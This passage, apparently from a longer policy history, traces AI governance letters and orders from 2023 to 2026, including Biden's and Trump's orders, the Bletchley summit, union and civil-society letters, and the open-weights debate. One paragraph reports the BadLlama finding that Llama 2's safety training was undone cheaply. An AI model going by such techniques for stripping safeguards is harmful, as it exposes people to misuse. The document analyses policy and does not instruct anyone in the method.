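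It is harder to show that the groups' letters changed anything. Laws that Congress passed in 2020 and 2022 already required guidance on agencies' use of AI. In May 2023, a month before the Leadership Conference asked for binding guidance, the White House announced that OMB would publish a draft for comment that year. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB must have been working on its 26-page draft before Biden signed the order. Biden did choose roughly the arrangement that the coalition had proposed in August, an order backed by OMB guidance. The letters may have encouraged him, but the people in government who had written the Blueprint could have produced the same result without them.

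### Who shaped the order, and how people received it

Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff who oversaw the work, described Biden's own interest in AI to the Associated Press. He said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard how software can clone a voice from three seconds of sound. At Camp David, Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which Reed said gave him more to worry about. Reed cited both present harms (the fakes) and a fear about the future (the rogue AI), without choosing between them.

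The reporting duty seems to have come from national security specialists. In December 2023 Politico reported that staff of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the government, had helped draft the order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had advised senators earlier in 2023 to make companies report very large training runs and computing clusters. The pause letter had also called for tracking large clusters, but Matheny had better access to the people drafting the order. People worried about catastrophe therefore probably influenced the order, though its text never mentions extinction.

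Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the order's attention to both the newest models and the systems that already affected people's rights. The ACLU was pleased with much of the order but complained that Biden had put off protecting people from AI in policing. Advocates of AI safety generally saw the reporting duty as a useful start, though it gave officials no power to act on what they learned. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the order "another critical step forward", while NetChoice, a lobby group for internet companies, called it an "AI Red Tape Wishlist". The US Chamber of Commerce saw promise in it but feared that regulators would use it to exceed their powers.

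### What survived the revocation

In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that revocation did not by itself undo what agencies had done under the order. On 23 January, Trump issued another order telling his advisers to review all of those actions (Federal Register, 2025).

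The rules for agencies' own AI survived better than the reporting duty. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized it, and the duty lapsed with the order. OMB's guidance for agencies had a firmer legal basis in laws from 2020 and 2022 and in an order that Trump himself signed in December 2020.

In April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. Friedler and Selbst were struck by how much stayed the same. Agencies must still test sensitive AI before they use it, get an independent review, monitor it and hear appeals, or stop using it. OMB merged AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into a single "high-impact" category, and gave agencies another 365 days to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Friedler and Selbst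 attribute the continuity partly to officials who had served under both presidents. They argue that any government would need such a document, since agencies had reported more than 2,000 uses of AI by 2024 and no central office could write separate rules for each.

The new memo does much less about discrimination. Agencies no longer have to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, or let them opt out. The memo drops the words "equity" and "bias", and OMB removed many school uses from the list of sensitive uses. The memo treats discrimination as a problem only where existing law forbids it, and Trump has declared the disparate impact doctrine, on which Upturn's tests depend, unconstitutional. An agency can now follow all the required procedures and still do little about a large, unintended gap between Black and white applicants.

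The provisions on private employers fared worse. On 21 January 2025 Trump revoked a 1965 order that barred federal contractors from discriminating and had been the main legal basis for guidance on their hiring software. Even before that, the workers and tenants in the groups' examples had gained little from Biden's order, because it offered them mostly advice.

Federal oversight of powerful models returned in 2026, for a different reason. On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity after reports that the newest models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. He had called off an earlier version when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*. According to Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability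 to decide which ones the order covers. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

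The scheme in Trump's AI order resembles Biden's less closely than PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months* (2026) claims. Biden made companies report on their models but never asked for access before release. His threshold was an amount of computing, whereas Trump's officials measure what a model can do, and only in hacking. Capabilities related to biological weapons or evading human control, which Biden's definition included, do not bring a model under the new order.

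The government has since gone further than the text of either order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. Business groups had accused Biden of abusing an emergency power that he used only to collect reports. Biden had published his criteria, whereas in early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

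## The open letter from unions and rights groups to Rishi Sunak

On 30 October 2023, trade unions and rights groups told Rishi Sunak in an open letter that his AI Safety Summit was "a missed opportunity". The summit, which would open two days later at Bletchley Park, was to focus on frontier AI, the British government's term for the most capable general-purpose models. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions, coordinated the letter with Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and the Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online.

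### Signatories, complaints and demands

More than 100 organisations and individuals signed the letter. According to the TUC, they included human-rights groups such as Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International, as well as Mozilla, the AI Now Institute in New York and several members of the House of Lords. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also lists Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council. The unions included Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists.

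The largest signatory, the International Trade Union Confederation, represents 191 million workers in 167 countries. The American AFL-CIO, which has 12.5 million members, signed separately although it belongs to the confederation, so the membership figures overlap. Few of those members had probably heard of the letter. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, had put her case to Kamala Harris in person in July, but no union took part in the Bletchley summit.

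The letter, about 300 words long, calls the summit "a closed door event" too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks, and objects that the companies behind the most powerful systems were also trying "to shape the rules". It says the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". Its examples of present harm include dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and predictive policing, which uses past data to guess where crime will happen or who will commit it. It also says a handful of technology companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

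The letter describes no specific cases, but some signatories knew of them. Worker Info Exchange had supported Uber drivers in a lawsuit over dismissals prompted by the company's fraud-detection software, and an Amsterdam appeal court had largely found for the drivers in April. Software of that kind was outside the summit's subject, but the artists' complaint was within it because the programs that imitated their work were built on large models, some made by companies that Sunak had invited.

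The signatories did not deny that AI might become more dangerous, and wrote that tackling present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is plausible for measures such as liability, which serve both purposes. It is less plausible for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because a regulator learns little about such testing from auditing hiring software.

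The signatories asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for a wide range of experts and for the communities most exposed to harm, at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not ask for any particular law, and the letter contains no provision that could later appear in an official text. The American groups that wrote to Biden had set deadlines and named the agencies that should meet them, so readers can check what those groups got.

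### The official list of participants

The government published its list of confirmed participants on 31 October, a day after the letter. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 120 bodies besides the host government:

| Type of participant | Number |
|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 |
| Companies and other industry bodies | 40 |
| Foreign governments | 27 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 |
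| Trade unions | 0 |

The first row overstates civil society's presence. About 18 of the 46 were universities or parts of them, and another ten or so were national academies, public bodies and research institutes, such as the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That leaves roughly 18 campaign groups, think tanks and foundations. About six of these worked mainly on extreme risks, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which had published the two warnings earlier that year. About six others were known for their work on present harms. Amnesty, Liberty and Privacy International were not on the list.

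Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The figures are for organisations rather than people, so the list doesn't show how many people each side sent. UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024) records that the government had still not published individuals' names in January 2024.

The complaint about unions was correct. The letter's description of civil society's part as "selective and limited" was also reasonable, but some of the organisers went further. Abby Burke, a policy manager quoted in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, said the government had excluded "critical expert and activist voices". Several of the best-known critics did attend, including the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body), Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for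 Democracy & Technology. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla, which both signed the letter, also had places at the summit.

On the first day, twelve of the participants issued a joint statement, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published as *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). The signatories included Alondra Nelson, who had led the drafting of the Blueprint, and Deborah Raji, known for her audits of face-recognition systems. The text in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* is much more specific than the letter to Sunak. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing, set rules on liability and give regulators power to impose penalties. They also wanted any new AI safety institute to be independent of industry and to study systems in use as well as in the laboratory. They acknowledged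 that the government had invited only a "small subset" of civil society and that they could not speak for everyone whom AI affects.

### Why the government wanted a small meeting

Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, announced in early October that about 100 people would attend. He said Bletchley Park was a small venue and the government wanted a tightly focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The only companies there would be those "building the most powerful models", so that the other attendees could scrutinise them. On 23 October the technology minister Paul Scully told MPs that the summit needed a "small but international discussion" to achieve its objectives (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

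A small meeting makes it easier for governments that distrust one another to agree, and the guests included the United States and China. But the final list does not fit Clifford's criterion for companies, because it included Sony, Palantir and the German defence company Helsing, none of which was building the most powerful models. It also included techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, so there was room for the TUC as well.

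Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer who had led the TUC until the previous year, asked the government whether it would invite the TUC, and whether the summit would cover hiring and firing by algorithm. Viscount Camrose, the minister who answered on 26 October, did not say whether the TUC would be invited. In UK Parliament's *Employment* (2023), he replied that the effects of AI on jobs and workers' rights were not the summit's focus. He thanked the unions for their analysis, promised to continue the conversation afterwards, and said that existing employment and equality law protected workers. Paddy Lillis, the general secretary of the shopworkers' union Usdaw (2023), said it was "no surprise" for a Conservative prime minister not to engage with unions.

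### Invitations and the choice of risks

The letter complains about both who was at the summit and what they would discuss. Camrose's answer suggests that the government first chose frontier AI as the subject, then left out the unions because their concerns lay elsewhere. The focus on extinction would therefore not have come from the company executives who attended. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on 25 September, said the summit would bring together a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area", a criterion that favours people who already think the area important.

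The complaint about access is stronger if applied to May than to the summit in November. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, two weeks after meeting privately with the heads of the three leading laboratories. If the companies influenced his choice of subject, they probably did so then, and a TUC delegate at the summit could not have changed it.

A wider guest list might not have changed the risks on the agenda, and the government could have covered more risks without inviting anyone else, as it did to some extent. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that one session had opened with a demonstration of bias (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Researchers had given a language model hints about a user's social class, and it gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working-class. Clifford said he considered bias a safety risk but that countries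 still disagreed about this. The participants discussed a harm to working-class people with no organisation representing workers present.

Emran Mian, a senior civil servant who testified beside Clifford, said that the contrast between groups worried about present harms and companies worried about existential risk was "massively oversold". The participants' joint statement gives his claim some support, since one signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. But the Labour MP Dawn Butler had asked him about organisations that felt left out, and he mostly described the range of risks that the invited groups cared about, without mentioning unions.

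The letter's remark about corporations shaping the rules best fits the second day, which Clifford told the committee had a separate invitation list. That day, Sunak met allied governments and nine AI developers, who agreed that governments could test new models for extreme risks before release. The developers helped decide how governments would check them. The agreement needed their consent because it was voluntary, whereas a law would not have. In their joint statement, the participants had asked for "enforceable regulatory mandates" instead of voluntary measures.

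### Lobbying before the letter

The letter came too late to affect much of the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit programme* (2023) had been public since 16 October, and officials would have been close to finishing the guest list. But the letter attracted a lot of press coverage. The campaign's own tally, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries for the following week, including the BBC's main evening news, though many of the articles were general reports on the summit. The coverage also reached officials, and Clifford presented the bias demonstration to MPs as an answer to reports that the summit had excluded the topic.

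Earlier pressure had a better chance of success. On 12 June, five days after Sunak announced the summit, a member of the House of Lords asked how he would include civil society and "those who have experienced algorithmic harm". Camrose described a meeting of countries, companies and researchers, but said officials were exploring how to represent civil society (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In July the Labour MP Darren Jones asked what consultation there had been with civil society about the summit. Scully pointed instead to a consultation on the government's paper on AI regulation, according to UK Parliament. By late September official descriptions of the summit listed civil-society groups among the participants, but had no separate category for people who had experienced algorithmic harm. The questions may have helped get civil society included, although Camrose's answer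 in June suggests that officials were already considering it.

The government also held 24 preparatory events with partners such as the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK. None of the six partners it named was a union or a rights group. In its summary of these events, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government reported that participants raised concerns about bias, job losses, deepfakes and regulatory capture. They also suggested a shared international assessment of the evidence on AI risks, which the summit later commissioned. The summary is weak evidence that participants influenced that decision, because it dates from the day before the summit opened, when officials already knew what they hoped to announce and could choose which suggestions to report. Ursula von der Leyen had also proposed an international scientific panel in September.

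### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

Some of the critics met that week at the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London and other parts of the country that ran from 30 October to 3 November and covered subjects outside the official summit's focus. It was not a protest, and its partners included Google DeepMind, Accenture and the software company Workday as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Open Data Institute. A rejected job applicant was then suing Workday in California over alleged discrimination by its screening tools.

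Industry and civil-society contributors wrote separate sections of the Fringe's later report, and both complained that the public debate neglects how AI affects people now. The civil-society contributors called for an act of Parliament that would let regulators demand information from companies and enforce their own decisions. The industry contributors wanted the government to address everyday worries and dispel hype so that more people would adopt AI. Putting present harms first can therefore suit companies too, if the government responds by reassuring the public instead of regulating.

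Connected by Data used the Fringe to try out the kind of participation the letter had asked for. Its People's Panel on AI brought together 11 members of the public from across England, most of whom knew little about AI. Over four days they attended Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried generative AI tools and discussed what they had learned with professional facilitators. On 3 November they presented seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists:

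1. a global governing body for AI that includes citizens and poorer countries;
2. a British system of governance with citizens at the centre of decisions;
3. efforts to raise awareness of AI at school, at home and at work;
4. training for workers, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into;
5. a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being;
6. a collaborative vision of AI that serves human needs;
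7. openness by everyone involved, for example through a protected record of a model's workings that investigators could open after a failure, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

The panel, made up of eleven ordinary people, also reviewed the summit. They wanted to hear more about current harms, particularly from social media, and about the power of technologists, but also about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". Eleven people are too few to represent a country. An organiser of the letter had convened the panel, but any resulting bias should have made its members less likely to raise catastrophic risks.

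On the summit's first day, ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that had signed the letter, made the more concrete demand that the government halt and roll back mass surveillance in Britain. It objected that the policing minister was pressing forces to double their face-recognition searches of stored images and to use live face-recognition cameras more widely. It also cited a warning by the government's surveillance commissioner that police had kept millions of pictures of innocent people which a court had told them to delete. Sunak could have acted on this demand without an international agreement. The police continued to expand their use of the technology, and in August 2025 the Labour government, which had replaced Sunak's, announced ten more vans with live face-recognition cameras.

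## Open-source advocates' letters around the Bletchley summit

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, signed the unions' letter to Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023 and published its own appeal, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, the next day. The statement, signed by scientists, executives and campaigners, defended AI models that anyone can download. On 3 November the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a similar case in a letter to President Biden, which had far fewer signatories and attacked regulation more sharply. Both groups feared that governments worried about catastrophe would restrict such models.

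The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that others can run the model on their own computers and retrain it. In 2023 most people called these models "open source", though developers often kept the training data and code private. Meta's Llama 2 was the best known. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered their strongest models only through services they controlled.

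### How opponents came to sign the same statement

The people who signed the Joint Statement disagreed about much of AI policy. They included Deborah Raji, Joy Buolamwini, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Abeba Birhane, known for her studies of racist and sexual material in training data. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng also signed, as did three people from the French company Mistral and Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z. Two signatories were serving ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan. The statement eventually had 1,821 signatories.

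The letter's wording allowed people with different views to sign it. The signatories wrote about "current and future harms" and "society-scale harm" but never mentioned extinction, so people could sign without saying whether they believed in that risk. The view they called "naive at best, dangerous at worst" was the extreme one that only tight proprietary control of the most important models can protect society. Someone who wants companies to test powerful models before release, or even to withhold a few, can also reject that view. The signatories warned against "the wrong kind of regulation" without saying which kind was wrong. Ng could read this as a warning against any rules for general-purpose models, and Kak as a warning against rules that large companies had written for themselves. Near the end, the signatories admitted having "different views on how open source AI should be managed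 and released".

The statement's signatories asked governments for very little. They wanted investment in a range of open approaches that would help independent researchers, give regulators better tools for monitoring large systems, and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. They proposed no law and addressed no particular government.

Signatories of the Joint Statement disagreed elsewhere about liability. A day later, Raji, Alondra Nelson and the AI Now Institute joined other participants at Bletchley in calling for liability rules. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had also signed the Joint Statement, warned with Kapoor and Bommasani in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that sufficiently serious liability for developers would amount to a ban on publishing weights, because a developer cannot control what strangers do with a downloaded model.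 They thought liability was much easier to justify for products that use a model than for the model itself. That position could satisfy both sides on hiring software, where a company sells the product, but it does not help when a criminal runs the model at home.

Despite the ministers' signatures, the statement probably reflected the French government's position more than it changed it. The signatories in France were already close to the government. Cédric O of Mistral had preceded Barrot as digital minister. Anne Bouverot, another signatory, co-chaired the French government's commission on AI, and LeCun, O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, were members. Later in November, France resisted the duties that the EU's AI Act would place on makers of general-purpose models.

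A week after Mozilla published the statement, its leaders explained more openly what had prompted it. In *A Third Way on AI* (2023), they wrote that some people were using "the fear of existential risk" to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. They thought the Bletchley summit had begun with too much attention to that fear. They were happier with Biden's order, which they said echoed years of work by researchers and activists on practical governance.

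### The a16z letter to Biden

Mensch and LeCun also signed the letter to Biden, along with a16z's founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. According to the Press Herald, other signatories included Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, who had tweeted that AI regulation was "a terrible idea". None of the present-harms researchers who had signed the Joint Statement are among the letter's known signatories.

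The signatories mainly objected that the order defined a "dual-use foundation model" too broadly. McNamara (2023), a supporter, summarizes their argument in *Open Source AI*. They argued that broad definitions would hold back open-source developers, who lack the large companies' money, and that America would fall behind economically and militarily. They also considered open models safer because outsiders could find their biases and security flaws. They asked the administration to keep consulting them so that the market would stay competitive.

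Martin Casado, the a16z partner who led the campaign, told the Press Herald that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. He said that most engineers were a "silent majority" who wanted to build things and had not lobbied anybody. Horowitz was blunter in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), where he called parts of the order, including its approach to open source, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". The firm had an interest of its own, as it led a large investment in Mistral a month after the letter.

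The definition was broad in one respect. It covered large models that somebody could easily modify to be good at certain dangerous tasks, and anyone can modify an open-weight model. But for the time being the duty to report applied only to training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on two trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took:

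6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 operations

This is less than a hundredth of the threshold. Narayanan and colleagues likewise noted that every open model released so far was well below it. A training run at the threshold would have taken about 28 million hours on an H100 chip even at full speed, and would have cost more than $50 million at two dollars an hour. The start-ups a16z claimed to speak for had nothing to report. The firm's argument about the future was stronger, because the Secretary of Commerce could change the criteria and computing gets cheaper every year.

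### The arguments over open weights

Outside scrutiny is the strongest reason for present-harms researchers to support open models. Buolamwini and Raji had audited commercial face-recognition products by submitting photographs and recording the mistakes. A researcher who has a model's weights can also repeat a test after the company has replaced the product, or change part of the model to see what causes an error, without the company's permission. Academics also benefit because few universities can afford to train a large model. In its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to the House of Lords, a16z argued that academics would be unable to take a meaningful part in such research without open models.

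Open models also let a company build a chatbot without paying OpenAI or Google for each use. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, says that people can use such a model without sharing their data. A hospital could run one on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. But Mozilla conceded that openness is not a cure-all and that companies can use it to strengthen their position. A start-up that builds on Llama, for example, still depends on Meta to train the next version.

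Opponents of open weights point out that nobody can recall them once they are released. If OpenAI learns that criminals are using one of its models to write malware, it can block their accounts, change the model or withdraw it. Meta cannot do this with copies of Llama on other people's computers. Users can also remove the safeguards. In October 2023 Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had undone the safety training of a version of Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. Once someone posts such a model online, thousands of others can use it without any skill. The NTIA also warned that nobody monitors how people use open models, which makes it easier to create fake sexual images of real people or spread disinformation in bulk.

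Narayanan and colleagues accepted that attackers can train the safeguards out of an open model, but thought it futile to try to keep capable AI away from bad actors, because training gets cheaper and enforcement would require ever more "draconian global surveillance". They preferred to protect what attackers might target, for instance by making laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. They pointed out that criminals already know how to make anthrax, so such checks are useful whether or not AI increases the danger. This approach works best when an attacker needs something from a supplier. It offers less protection to a woman whose former partner makes fake pornography of her on his own computer.

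### The false claim about the black box

Casado's main argument about safety compared models to ordinary software. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, prepared for senators in December, Casado (2023) described thousands or even millions of people examining each line of open code for flaws. Programmers can read code, but a model's published weights are a long list of numbers, and looking at them does not show why the model gives a particular answer. Researchers therefore call such models black boxes, and if that is right, the comparison with software is much weaker.

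The firm answered that this problem no longer existed. In both the letter to Biden and the evidence to the Lords, it wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* from If Anyone Builds It. Casado told the senators that recent advances "have now solved this problem". The repetition seems to have come from reusing a text, since long passages about China in the evidence to the Lords and the statement to senators are almost identical except for the name of the country whose leadership is at stake.

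The claim was false. Lovely's *Lies and deception* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that tries to work out what happens inside models, as calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Carmack later said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the claim "clearly incorrect", but said the question did not matter much to him. After critics pressed him, Casado also admitted that it was untrue. Both admissions appear in If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign to stop the development of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by a16z or any signatory to correct the record with either government.

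Researchers have since made some progress. Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The research group Transluce studied one of Meta's small Llama models and found that the question activated parts associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the parts for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but thought it was still far from a general understanding of how language models work. Transluce could run the experiment because Meta had published the model's weights, so the result supports the case for openness better than a16z's claim did.

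The false claim does not seem to have persuaded officials. The Lords committee recommended a "nuanced" approach to open and closed models, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. In 2024 the NTIA listed research into explaining models as work the government might fund, which suggests it did not consider the problem solved. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since said that understanding what models are thinking is "of overriding importance".

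### Marginal risk and the Commerce Department's consultation

Biden's order started an official inquiry into open weights before either group published its letter, so neither letter can have caused it. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public about models with "widely available" weights and report on their risks and benefits. Mozilla welcomed the consultation.

Advocates of openness had good reason to think the department might restrict open models. The Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) cites a report in *The Atlantic* that officials were considering a blockade on general-purpose AI programs. It also quotes Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, who said in December 2023 that he had a team "working on what's the answer" for large language models.

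On 25 March 2024, nearly 50 organisations and academics sent the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, a letter organised by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology. According to Mozilla (2024), the signatories asked her department to judge open models by their marginal risk compared with closed ones, a test taken from research at Stanford and Princeton. They also wanted policy to concentrate on how people use AI, and did not want national security agencies to decide the matter alone.

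Marginal risk is the extra harm people can do with an open model, compared with what they could do without it. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt some kind of fraud. With no AI, 50 of them succeed. With closed models, which refuse most requests for help, 52 succeed. If an open model is also available, 54 succeed. The open model's marginal harm is two successful frauds a year, even though all 54 successful fraudsters may have used it. A ban on the model would prevent only those two, so blaming it for all 54 exaggerates the benefit of a ban.

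The marginal harm depends on the baseline. Compared with a world without AI, it doubles to four frauds a year. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten further models each add two frauds a year, none looks alarming alone, but together they add 20, and nobody can withdraw the models. The test also depends on who has the burden of proof. In its August letter to Biden, the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted agencies to show that AI was safe before they used it. In March 2024 it wanted the government to show that open models added risk before restricting them. The two demands are consistent if, as the center thought, the danger lies mainly in how people use a model.

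The department adopted much of this reasoning. In July 2024 NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was too little evidence about marginal risk to show either that restrictions were "currently appropriate" or that they "will never be appropriate in the future". The agency advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act if a model crossed one. The government might then require a licence before release, or allow access only through a hosted service. The agency said such measures would need significant evidence because they would burden developers heavily.

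The NTIA also agreed that the number of parameters was a poor measure of danger, but for a different reason from a16z's. The order's definition could miss dangerous models as well as cover harmless ones. The eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion version of the older Llama 2 on several tests, but was too small to meet the definition. Some models for designing biological molecules are even smaller.

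The March letter is better evidence of influence than either of the 2023 letters, because its signatories named a test before the department decided and the NTIA then used it. But the Stanford and Princeton researchers had already published their work, and officials could have found it without the letter. The NTIA also rejected part of what the advocates wanted. It thought the government should be able to require audits of some closed models, because what they can do today shows what open models will soon be able to do.

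The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions are most effective during that time, because no law can remove an ability from files that people have already copied. The agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

After Trump revoked Biden's order, federal policy moved further towards openness. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) welcomed the administration's AI Action Plan for putting open source at its centre. They attributed the change partly to China's rapid progress, a more plausible explanation than a delayed effect of the 2023 letter. The firm also had better access to the White House, where its former partner Sriram Krishnan had become an adviser on AI.

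### The industry letter of July 2026

China's progress later became a reason to restrict open models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) summarises Axios reporting that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models. One proposal would have let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about innovation had blocked every attempt, but some of them, including Krishnan, had since left.

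On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that open models spread the economic benefits of AI and save customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they thought that defenders needed models as good as those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models created single points of failure. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and no "premature restrictions".

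News reports disagree about who signed because the list kept growing. The copy in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 names and leaves out OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported that day. By the next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32, including OpenAI. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 names by 2 August. The later copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has about 270, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but still not Anthropic.

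| Date of the list | Signatories | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | No | No | No |
| 25 July | 32 | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Late July | 77 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 August | 235 | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Later in August | About 270 | Yes | Yes | No |

People from Mozilla, Meta, Mistral and a16z had signed the Joint Statement in 2023, and these organizations also backed this letter. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy & Technology did not sign it, and it does not mention discrimination or regulatory oversight, which mattered to those groups. Most signatories were companies, many of which make money when other people run open models. For example, Nvidia sells the chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers.

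Three days later, Dario Amodei replied on behalf of Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He agreed with the signatories that open models increase competition and give customers more control. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Such tests could also benefit Anthropic commercially because it sells only closed models, but they would apply to its own products and exempt less capable models.

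Amodei disputed the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily bought materials, whereas a defence would take years even in the best case. This is a reason to judge each danger separately, since a company can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, while vaccinating a country takes much longer.

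### Open-weight capability and misuse in 2026

Governments now have little time to make policy. According to Anthropic, distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one, can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. Many of the companies that distill on a large scale publish their models' weights. The NTIA took about nine months to consult the public and report. If a government began a similar inquiry when a closed model gained a dangerous skill, anyone might be able to download a model with the same skill before the inquiry ended.

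It is less clear how much harm open models already add. The industry letter contains no figures on misuse. Amodei wrote that pre-release tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open models safer. Such tests measure what a model can do, but estimating its marginal risk also requires knowing what the same attackers could do with closed models or with open models already available.

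## Kamala Harris's London speech of 1 November 2023

On 1 November 2023, the day after Mozilla published its statement on openness, Vice President Kamala Harris argued in a London speech that governments should define AI safety more broadly. Her speech gave official backing to a complaint that critics of the extinction framing had been making since March. She spoke at the American embassy during the first day of Rishi Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park, 50 miles away. She was due at the summit the next day. She talked for 15 minutes to about 250 guests, including the former prime minister Theresa May, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023).

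### From bioweapons to a lost health plan

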